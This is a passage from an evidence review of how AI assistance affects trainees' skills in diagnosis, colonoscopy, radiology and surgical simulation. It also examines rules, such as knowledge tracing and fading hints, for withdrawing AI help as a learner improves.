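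In the third experiment, 243 adults pretended to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones (or the reverse, for half the participants). Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting. Two of the three groups then had help from a simulated AI that was wrong on every sample with 60% dark cells and 40% light, and right on all the others. After 60 samples, everyone classified 25 more without the AI. The table shows the error rates on the 60/40 samples.

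| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had never used the AI found the task easy. Those who had used it without a warning made four times as many errors once they no longer had it, and they tended to classify evenly mixed samples the way the AI would have. This is direct evidence of mis-skilling, although the test came within minutes and participants were not treating patients. It does not show whether such errors would last through months of correction by supervisors, or whether months of using the AI would make them more persistent.

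The experiment also suggests that being able to do the work is not always enough to check it. The participants knew the rule and could apply it. More than 80% of those with AI said they had noticed it making errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Many still followed the AI. They seem to have lacked the confidence, or perhaps the motivation, to overrule it.

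Warnings are easy to give, but the results are mixed. In this experiment, the warning barely changed how often people followed the AI. Once the AI was off, the warned group did not differ significantly from either the unwarned group or people who had never used the AI. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples while the AI was on, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was clearly more than chance, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

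Physicians may need more than a reminder that AI makes mistakes, because the reminder doesn't tell them which answers are wrong. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an extra step meant to make physicians consider how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses. Their accuracy did not improve, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions.

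### A year of AI under supervision

The longest study of medical students suggests the opposite. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed 372 fourth- and fifth-year students at three Chinese universities through 12 months of hospital rotations. AI systems marked suspicious spots on scans and suggested diagnoses from patients' records, and senior doctors supervised the students' use of them. At the start, after six months and after a year, the students filled in questionnaires about how they used AI, how well they understood it and how critically they thought.

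Students' average critical-thinking score rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale. Students who used AI one standard deviation more at the start scored, on average, 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking a year later, after adjusting for earlier scores.

The AI may not have caused the improvement. Every student spent the year examining patients and discussing them with senior doctors, which should improve anyone's thinking. There was no comparison group that did the same rotations without AI, so we can't tell whether using it helped, hindered or made no difference. Conscientious students may also have used AI more and learned faster. Adjusting for earlier scores corrects only for differences in where students started, so it would not remove the effect of faster learning.

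The questionnaires are another problem because the students rated themselves. They scored higher on critical thinking by agreeing with statements such as "I monitor my reasoning processes during diagnostic decision-making". In Teng and colleagues' trial, AI raised students' confidence whether or not it improved their answers, so self-ratings are a particularly poor measure here. The questionnaire on AI use also asked how critically students evaluated the AI's recommendations, so a student who considers themselves critical would score high on both AI use and critical thinking.

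Yang and colleagues say that their results cannot establish cause and may not apply to unsupervised use. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial about this study and Teng's trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that supervision may explain why only one of them looks encouraging. That is plausible, but Yang's students were also further along in their training, and the studies measured different things. A better test would give all students the same AI, randomly assign half of them to discuss its output with a supervisor, and then have everyone diagnose new cases without the AI.

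### DEFT-AI

Abdulnour and colleagues proposed DEFT-AI, a five-step method for supervising trainees who use AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides, compares it to the One-Minute Preceptor, a short script that busy doctors use to teach between patients. With the chest-pain patient, the steps might go as follows.

1. Diagnosis: The supervisor asks what the resident thinks is wrong and what they typed into the AI, to separate the resident's reasoning from the AI's output. The missing second blood pressure could come to light here.
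2. Evidence: The supervisor asks what supports and what contradicts the diagnosis, and whether the resident read the sources that the AI cited.
3. Feedback: The resident says where their own reasoning differed from the AI's and works out which was right.
4. Teaching: The supervisor explains the medical point, that unequal blood pressures suggest a tear, and the point about AI, that its list can only reflect what the resident entered.
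5. AI recommendation: The supervisor advises the resident on how to use AI safely from then on.

The steps require the resident to do each part of a check: state an expectation, look for a mismatch and decide who was right. Enough practice should also teach the resident when to overrule the AI, which warnings alone seem to teach poorly.

A resident who consulted the AI first may present its reasoning as their own without realizing it, and a supervisor using this method could not easily tell. AAAAI (2026), the American allergists' society, suggests that supervisors have trainees think aloud, but that only helps if trainees have some reasoning of their own to share. A one-line diagnosis written before opening the AI would give the supervisor a point of comparison. DEFT-AI comes from a review article, not a trial, so its effect on trainees' unaided diagnoses is still unknown.

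### Must a checker be able to do the work?

Those who think so can point out that the most dangerous errors are often omissions. If the AI's list leaves out the tear in the aorta, nothing on the list draws attention to it, so only someone who can write such a list will notice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. If an AI immediately classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the resident may get good at verifying answers but never learn to produce one. An experienced surgeon can test the AI's plan against years of cases, whereas a trainee "may instead use the AI recommendation as the framework itself". *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. The programming trials give some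 support, since programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

Others reply that checking is often easier than doing. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, and a programmer can run a test on code they could not have written. Doctors already rely on scanners and laboratory machines whose work they could not do by hand. If AI also becomes better than doctors at producing diagnoses, students could spend the hours they now use to practise that skill on something patients still need from them. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes one possible future in which the core of a physician's competence shifts from memorising to validating the AI's output, fitting it to the patient's situation and overseeing its ethical use.

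Trainees seem able to check work they couldn't do themselves only when there is an independent test of it. For example, they can look up whether a case the AI cites is in the law reports. There is no such test for the AI's choice of which legal argument to lead with, or for a list of possible diagnoses until further results come back, so trainees must rely on their own judgment to check these.

### The calculator comparison

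People who favour dropping old skills often cite calculators. Teachers and parents once feared that calculators would destroy children's arithmetic, but Ong and colleagues note that this fear proved unfounded as schools protected core skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning.

The research on calculators is reassuring, but it supports a narrower claim. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found no harm to mathematical skills, and gains when pupils could use calculators in both lessons and tests.

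The pupils in Hembree and Dessart's analysis were still learning arithmetic the ordinary way. The results therefore support adding calculators to unaided practice, but provide little evidence on whether calculators can replace it. The fourth-grade result, if it is real, suggests that calculators can be introduced too early.

Calculators also differ from AI in that they almost never get a sum wrong, so pupils rarely need to catch their errors. Pupils must still decide what to calculate, whereas an AI can make that decision for them. Ong and colleagues similarly call the analogy imperfect because AI is moving into judgment, interpretation and communication. Schools eventually dropped some skills, such as finding square roots by hand, but the closest equivalents in medicine may be routine conversions and memorised reference tables, not the framing of a case.

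### Whether human review still improves good systems

If an AI is already very accurate, a person who reviews its work can make it worse. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of cases the reviewer gets right when the AI is right, and *w* the share they get right when it is wrong. Accuracy after review is then

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

The mammogram experiment provides values for *r* and *w*. If the readers behaved the same way with better systems, the results would be as follows.

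| AI's accuracy alone | After review by inexperienced readers | After review by very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 71% |
| 90% | 74% | 79% |
| 95% | 77% | 80% |

Very experienced readers would slightly improve the weakest system's results and make the other systems' results worse. Real readers would probably defer more to a system they knew to be 95% accurate, so the table overstates the harm. Still, the table shows that review becomes harder to justify as AI improves, because readers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn. It doesn't support dropping training in the underlying skill, since inexperienced readers do worse at every level of AI accuracy.

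There are signs of this problem in practice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with GPT-4 scored about 76% on written cases, barely more than the 74% scored by physicians with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 would have scored higher on these cases if they had accepted its answers.

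More recent evidence is less one-sided. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the model alone, so it seems that even students can add something. In Xu's skin disease study, the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did much better when an image had atypical symptoms or unrelated features. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that AI led first-year residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. Giving beginners the AI was clearly better for those patients than withholding it, whatever its effect on the residents' learning.

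Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which findings to include. An AI with perfect reasoning would still miss the torn aorta if nobody measured the blood pressure in both arms. Trainees therefore have the most reason to practise examining patients, framing cases and recognising unusual ones without AI. They have less reason to practise unaided on tasks such as spotting subtle signs on a routine image, where a good AI may already do better than most of the people who review its work.

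Trainees also don't acquire these skills for all of medicine at once. Greengrass points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. The advanced residents who rejected wrong estimates about breast cancer might have been as easy to mislead as first-years about a rare bone tumour. Hospitals that want trainees to work without AI before checking its output would do better to set that requirement for each kind of case than for a whole year of training.

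## Months of practice with AI: endoscopy, radiology and surgery

Most of the trials described so far lasted minutes or hours, but a hospital trainee may use the same AI system for years. Colonoscopy is the best place to study long-term effects, because some hospitals have used AI there since at least 2021 and routinely record how much their doctors find. Studies of experienced doctors have produced conflicting results, and very few studies have tested what trainees can do without AI after months of using it.

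### Polyp detectors and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall while slowly withdrawing the camera. One of the main aims is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

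Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas. A tiny growth also counts as much as a large one.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with a detector and 36.7% without. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a detector for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. These comparisons concern how well doctors perform with a detector, so they don't show how well doctors work without one once they are used to having it.

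### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that had introduced a detector in late 2021. The detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the detector arrived.

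| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any additional growths they missed were mostly less serious.

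Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the detector and were less focused and motivated when it was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when a detector was on. A change in how the doctors looked for polyps is more plausible than forgetting, because each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and was unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like.

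The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the three months after they introduced AI, up from 795. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but as Zhou notes, the study has no withdrawal times. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which should raise it. For more than a third of patients, the reason for the examination is unknown.

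The last row of the table supports this objection. A good detector should have raised the doctors' detection rate above their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%, but with AI they reached only 25.3%. They may have lost skill, with the detector making up for about half of the loss. But hurried examinations, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have produced this pattern by lowering the rate both with and without AI.

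The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. At one centre, it fell by 12 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly be regression to the mean.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it, and found only this study. The review treats it as an early signal, which seems right. The signal concerns the loss of existing skill, since the 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. A trainee who has never searched a bowel without AI marking the screen is in a different position, and could turn out better or worse.

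### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline over three years at a Japanese centre that had put detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with a detector to 2,356 similar patients examined without one. They also tracked the doctors' learning curves by keeping a running total of how their results compared with an expected rate. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without a detector, while those who started lower showed no significant change there.

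Over three years, doctors could improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a small loss of skill. The study also can't answer the question for beginners, because Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices.

A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the detector's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors in the rooms without a detector found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. If the letter is right, this would matter for training, because a trainee could learn to look for tiny polyps and still score well on the usual measure. But patients were not randomly assigned, and invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the rooms without AI may simply have had sicker patients.

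*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did include less experienced doctors. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without a detector, then with one, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rate Norway uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

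| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped only the less experienced group, and only while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to help both groups and the benefit to last. The less experienced group's final rate of 36.3% overstates any lasting gain, because the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the first phase (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For a doctor who started at 31.9%, that interval corresponds to a final rate of about 27% to 39%.

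This is the best evidence so far that months with a detector do not damage a fairly new endoscopist's unaided work. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one would fall outside the interval. But the estimate does not adjust for differences between patients. Those in the last phase were older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. Both differences should have raised the detection rate, so they could hide a small loss. The study also had no group that never used AI. The doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and might have improved over that time without AI. If so, an unchanged rate would be a loss compared with the rate they would otherwise have reached.

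Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the detector by the time they took the test, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. If so, the loss wears off once a doctor gives up the detector, but someone who uses one every day may still do worse when a fault forces them to work without it.

### Randomising patients or randomising trainees

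Several randomised trials have studied trainee endoscopists. In the best known, in Hong Kong, trainees who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies examined 766 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a review by the same group, AI raised the trainees' adenoma detection rate by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 41%. The relative increase was 58% for beginners and 36% for more experienced trainees.

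This is good evidence that patients benefit when a beginner has a detector. But the researchers randomized patients, not trainees, so a trainee could examine one patient with AI and the next without it. The trial therefore measured assisted performance and can't show whether anyone learned from the AI.

The design could even make the detector appear less useful when trainees learn from it. A trainee who learns from the detector to recognise flat polyps will also find more of them in patients examined without AI, which shrinks the gap between the two groups of patients. If the trainee instead comes to depend on the detector's boxes and searches carelessly without them, the gap widens and the detector appears more useful. Budzyń and colleagues think this second effect may have inflated the benefit in earlier trials with experienced doctors.

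A smaller Japanese trial has the same limitation. *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023) compared examinations that six trainees did with and without AI. With AI, the detection rate was no different, but the trainees missed fewer adenomas. These results are compatible because the detection rate counts each patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds or misses.

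To find out what trainees learn, researchers have to train some with AI and others without it, then test both groups without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, approximated this comparison using records from Kraków. Three endoscopists had trained with a detector and three without, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues then looked at the first 1,000 examinations each endoscopist did unaided after training.

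Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and easier to miss, and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera. Orzeszko and colleagues think the detector's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every box the detector draws gets used to examining the bowel wall closely, and may keep the habit when working without it.

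This explanation is attractive, but it describes the opposite of what happened in Poland, and the comparison included only six doctors, despite having 6,000 patients. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which detection rates among trainees ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three will often differ by 4 points by chance. The six doctors were not randomly assigned, and they may have had different mentors. The study therefore justifies running a proper trial before giving every trainee a detector.

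The University of Thessaly in Greece has registered such a trial, *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, with a start date of February 2026. The trial randomly assigns ten trainees to learn with or without a detector for a year, then switches them. The main measure is the share of adenomas they miss at the end of the first year and again after the switch.

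If the trainees take these tests without AI, the first will show whether a year with a detector makes beginners better or worse at searching on their own. The second will give direct evidence on the order of training, because one group will have practised with AI first and then without it, and the other group the reverse. Effects that carry over from the first year, which would be a nuisance in a drug trial, are what this comparison needs to measure.

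However, with only ten trainees, five in each group, a difference would have to reach about 1.5 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. The trial could detect a very large benefit or harm, but would probably miss anything smaller. To detect smaller effects, several hospitals would need to run the same trial and pool their results.

### Radiology residents

The evidence on radiology residents is even more limited. The experiment in which residents saw AI estimates while judging breast scan reports shows which residents are easy to mislead, but not how a year of reading scans with AI affects how well they read scans without it.

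Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support. A resident who knows that software will check every scan might likewise search less carefully, even before it has marked anything.

A long trial would be easier to run in radiology than in endoscopy. A department could randomly assign half of its residents to use AI for routine work, then test all of them twice a year, without AI, on the same set of old scans with known diagnoses. Because every resident would read the same scans, a change in patients or workload could not distort the results as it may have in Poland.

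### AI as a surgical instructor

A detector helps with the work itself, but AI can also teach by scoring a trainee's performance. A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal has tested this in several trials with medical students, most of whom had little or no surgical experience. The students remove a virtual brain tumour on a simulator with two handles that push back like real instruments. One controls a suction device that removes tissue, and the other controls forceps that lift tissue and stop bleeding. After several five-minute practice operations, they attempt a longer, more realistic one without feedback. An AI system trained on recordings of neurosurgeons and students scores the students from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

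In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), 70 students got feedback from an AI tutor after each practice operation, feedback from a surgical resident watching remotely, or no feedback. The AI tutor measured four things, including bleeding and the force on the forceps, and showed students videos about the ones they had not mastered. By the last practice operation, the AI group averaged a score of 0.14, while the other two groups remained near −0.6. On a realistic operation, the AI group was still about half a point ahead.

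Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, tested a tutor that also spoke during the operation. The 97 students were in three groups: one had this tutor, another had a resident teaching beside them, and a third saw only their scores after each attempt. In the last practice operation, the AI group scored 0.33 higher than the resident-taught group, but they were still getting spoken help from the AI. On the realistic operation, without the voice, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly.

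In both trials, surgeons who did not know how the students had trained also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale.

| Teaching | Fazlollahi and colleagues | Yilmaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 4.63 | 4.30 |
| Human teacher | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Comparison group | 3.86 (no feedback) | 3.47 (scores only) |

The AI tutor's advantage over the human teacher is much smaller in the human ratings than in the AI scores, and neither difference is statistically significant. One reason may be that the human teachers didn't know what the AI was measuring, while the AI tutors taught some of the things the scoring system rewarded. The human ratings are also imperfect, since the two surgeons in the later trial often disagreed.

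Training students on a few measurements also had side effects. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) examined 180 measures of how students operated in the 2022 trial, most of which were not part of the AI's feedback. Between the first and last practice operations, 52 measures changed significantly among students with the AI tutor but not among those without feedback. Chance alone would produce about nine significant changes in 180.

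Students with the AI tutor did less damage to healthy brain tissue and reached the standard set by 14 neurosurgeons. But they also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumour more slowly than students who got no feedback, which took them further from the experts. The tutor's instructions covered gentle, steady movement but not speed. A human teacher might have noticed a student becoming too cautious. The result shows that correct advice on a few points can distort the rest of a skill, whereas mis-skilling usually refers to the effect of incorrect advice.

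### Combining the AI with a teacher

Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tried to combine the benefits of AI and human instruction. An AI system monitored 87 students, in three groups, for errors during simulated surgery. In the first group, it spoke directly to the student. In the second, it alerted a surgical resident, who read out its exact words. In the third, it alerted a resident who could explain the problem in their own words.

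On the realistic operation, students in the third group scored −0.14, compared with −0.35 for those with the AI voice and −0.32 for those who heard the AI's words from a human. The wording probably mattered. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the AI's warning about blood loss as "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance," which tells a beginner what is wrong but not how to fix it.

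The advantage is uncertain, though. Everyone in the third group was taught by the same resident, who may just have been a good teacher. On the final practice operation, also without feedback, the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. The trial also had no group taught by a human without AI alerts, so it can't show how much the alerts added.

Giglio and colleagues also cite a crossover trial from their laboratory in which AI feedback improved students' performance after a period of human teaching. They propose that an expert first explain the purpose of the operation, and that AI measurements come in later sessions. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a 2026 meta-analysis, similarly concludes that AI works best as an addition to an expert. It describes a trial that did not use virtual reality. Students who used an AI self-assessment system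 as well as an expert tutor did better in a practical exam, and did better still with more AI sessions.

Each McGill trial described here consisted of a single session of about 90 minutes, without a delayed test. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI can teach a movement in one session, but not that students retain it until they treat a patient.

### Marking a polyp and correcting a mistake

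A polyp detector draws a box around a growth as soon as it appears on the screen, often before a trainee would have noticed it. The trainee still practises deciding whether the growth is a polyp, but gets less practice at searching. The surgical tutor, by contrast, speaks during an operation only after the student has strayed from expert performance for more than a second, so the student always acts first.

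The surgical tutor's help also fades without anyone planning it, because students who make fewer errors hear fewer corrections. Davidovic and colleagues counted the corrections in Giglio's trial and found that they fell by about a third between the second and third practice operations among students whose teacher chose the wording. A polyp detector, by contrast, draws as many boxes around suspected polyps in an endoscopist's thousandth examination as in the first.

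The guidance hypothesis predicts that students will come to depend on a voice that corrects them throughout the operation. Yilmaz and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. The AI group's lead in the AI's scores shrank once the voice stopped, but the surgeons still rated that group's realistic operations higher than those of students who had only seen their scores afterwards. Immediate correction may therefore do little harm if it follows the trainee's own action.

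Hospitals could use polyp detectors in the same way. A trainee would withdraw the camera once with the detector off and mark every polyp they saw, then inspect the bowel again with the detector on. The second pass would protect the patient and show the trainee what they had missed, but it would make the examination longer. The mammography experiment suggests that trainees who expect a second pass may hurry through the first. Supervisors could discourage this by recording what each trainee finds before the detector comes on.

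## Rules for withdrawing AI help as a trainee improves

If an AI gives experts as much help as it gives beginners, its help will not decrease as a trainee improves, so a hospital or firm needs a rule for reducing it. For residents learning to diagnose chest pain, this could mean giving hints instead of a complete list of possible causes. The rule can be based on a calendar, an estimate of the trainee's competence, the trainee's latest response or the trainee's own wishes.

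| Rule | When the AI gives less help |
|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | It gives full lists in the first month, hints in the second and nothing in the third. |
| Competence threshold | It stops giving lists once the resident has probably mastered chest pain. |
| Response by response | It gives a smaller hint after a good answer and a larger one after a poor answer. |
| Learner control | It gives whatever the resident asks for. |

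Researchers have mostly tested these rules separately. Some experiments measured what people could do afterwards without AI, while others only checked whether the software behaved as intended.

### A fixed calendar

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule to run because nobody has to assess the trainees and everyone knows in advance when the help will end. A residency director could turn off the AI for the last two weeks of every rotation. But a resident who has seen 40 patients with chest pain would lose the AI on the same day as one who has seen four. Older scaffolding programs that reduced help on a timetable did no better than those that kept it constant.

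Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a workplace training tool that withdraws help at a fixed stage of a project rather than on a set date. The learner might be designing an AI service that answers staff questions about training courses. They first write a response, which the software locks before any coaching starts. An AI coach then asks questions and gives limited help while the learner writes and tests a specification. In the last stage, the learner gets a new scenario, and the software blocks the coach and hides the earlier work.

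Kadir ran 120 scripted projects through the tool, without human learners, and all 3,990 checks came out as expected. This shows that software can enforce the rule, but not how the rule affects learning.

### Estimating mastery

A threshold rule needs a numerical measure of competence. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for tutoring software in the 1990s, provides one. It treats a skill as either mastered or not and, after each answer, updates the probability that the learner has mastered it.

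Let *p* be the current probability that the learner has mastered the skill. The slip rate *s* is the chance that someone who has mastered it still gets a problem wrong. The guess rate *g* is the chance that someone who has not mastered it gets a problem right. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*],

and after a wrong answer it becomes

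*p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

The learner may also have learned something from the problem. If *t* is the chance that one problem turns a learner without the skill into one with it, the estimate for the next problem is

*p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*.

Suppose a resident chooses diagnoses for written chest-pain cases from five options. The program starts with *p* = 0.30, *s* = 0.10, *g* = 0.20 and *t* = 0.15. If the resident gets the first case right without help, *p* rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.93 and then 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, a common choice, the AI would stop giving lists after the third case. If the resident got the third case wrong instead, *p* would fall from 0.93 to 0.68, and the AI would keep giving lists.

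Now suppose the AI is available during these cases. A resident who has not mastered chest pain can copy its answer, so the chance of a correct answer without mastery might rise to 0.80. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate of mastery after the first correct answer is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) = 0.33, and the learning step raises it to only 0.43.

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate from unaided answers | Estimate from answers with AI |
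|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Even the estimates in the last column are generous, because most of their rise comes from assuming that residents learn as much from a case with AI as without it. If they copied the answers and learned nothing, three correct answers would raise the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.38.

A program that left the guess rate at 0.20 while the AI was on would make a worse mistake. After three copied answers, its estimate would reach 0.99 and it would declare the resident ready to work alone. Programs and supervisors should therefore judge readiness on unaided work. In an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* found that those with an AI tutor attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. Their higher accuracy would be weak evidence that they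 could work without the tutor.

Knowledge tracing has weaknesses even when every answer is unaided. The standard version assumes that people never forget, so if a resident's estimate reaches 0.99 in March and they see no more cases, it is still 0.99 in December. It also needs answers that are clearly right or wrong, but a resident can name the right disease for a bad reason.

### Choosing the next problem

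In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues built a tutor for a Python course. Students rarely submitted a correct program the first time, often because of typing mistakes, so knowledge tracing would have rated them as never mastering anything. The tutor instead estimates each student's starting level, highest likely level and speed of learning. These estimates depend partly on how many serious attempts the student makes and on the quality of their conversations with an AI tutor. The system then chooses the next problem from four difficulty levels.

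Chung and colleagues tested a system that chooses problems for students in a five-month course at ten high schools in Taipei. They randomly assigned students to either the system's choices or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The gain is modest but worthwhile, since the course took no extra teaching time. The researchers also equate it to as much as six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

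Both groups had the same AI tutor throughout the course, so the trial did not test when to withdraw one. It does show that a good running estimate of competence can improve unaided performance. A hospital could use such an estimate to choose a resident's next practice case, whatever it decides about AI help.

### Adjusting help after each response

Software can also adjust its help within a single task. Hou and colleagues distinguished how much work an AI does from which decisions it leaves to the learner, and built a programming tutor on that distinction. For each exercise, they listed in advance the decisions the program depends on, such as whether a bus ride at exactly 9:00 counts as peak or off-peak.

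When a learner is stuck on a decision, the tutor names the decision and points to where the answer can be found. If that fails, it gives a more specific hint, and if that fails too, it works through a smaller problem with the same structure. After three unsuccessful attempts, it makes that one decision for the learner, explains why and continues. Whenever the learner makes progress, the next round of help starts with the smallest hint.

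In their experiment, 131 adults completed three Python tasks, each with a different tutor: the adaptive tutor, an unrestricted tutor that did whatever the learner asked, and a question-only tutor that asked only questions until the learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time. Learners asked the adaptive and unrestricted tutors to write code about equally often, in roughly half of the sessions. The unrestricted tutor produced a complete program in 60% of sessions, while the question-only tutor gave away the full answer in 16% and the adaptive tutor in 6%. Learners found the adaptive tutor less frustrating than the question-only tutor but more frustrating than the unrestricted one.

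The 6% figure makes the adaptive tutor look stricter than it was. It wrote an average of 25 lines of code per session, compared with 15 for the unrestricted tutor, because it supplied code in pieces as learners settled each decision. That fits the principle, but learners could also get the tutor to make a decision for them by waiting through three hints. Nobody took a test without the tutors afterwards, so the experiment shows that this kind of fading is feasible but not that people learn more from it.

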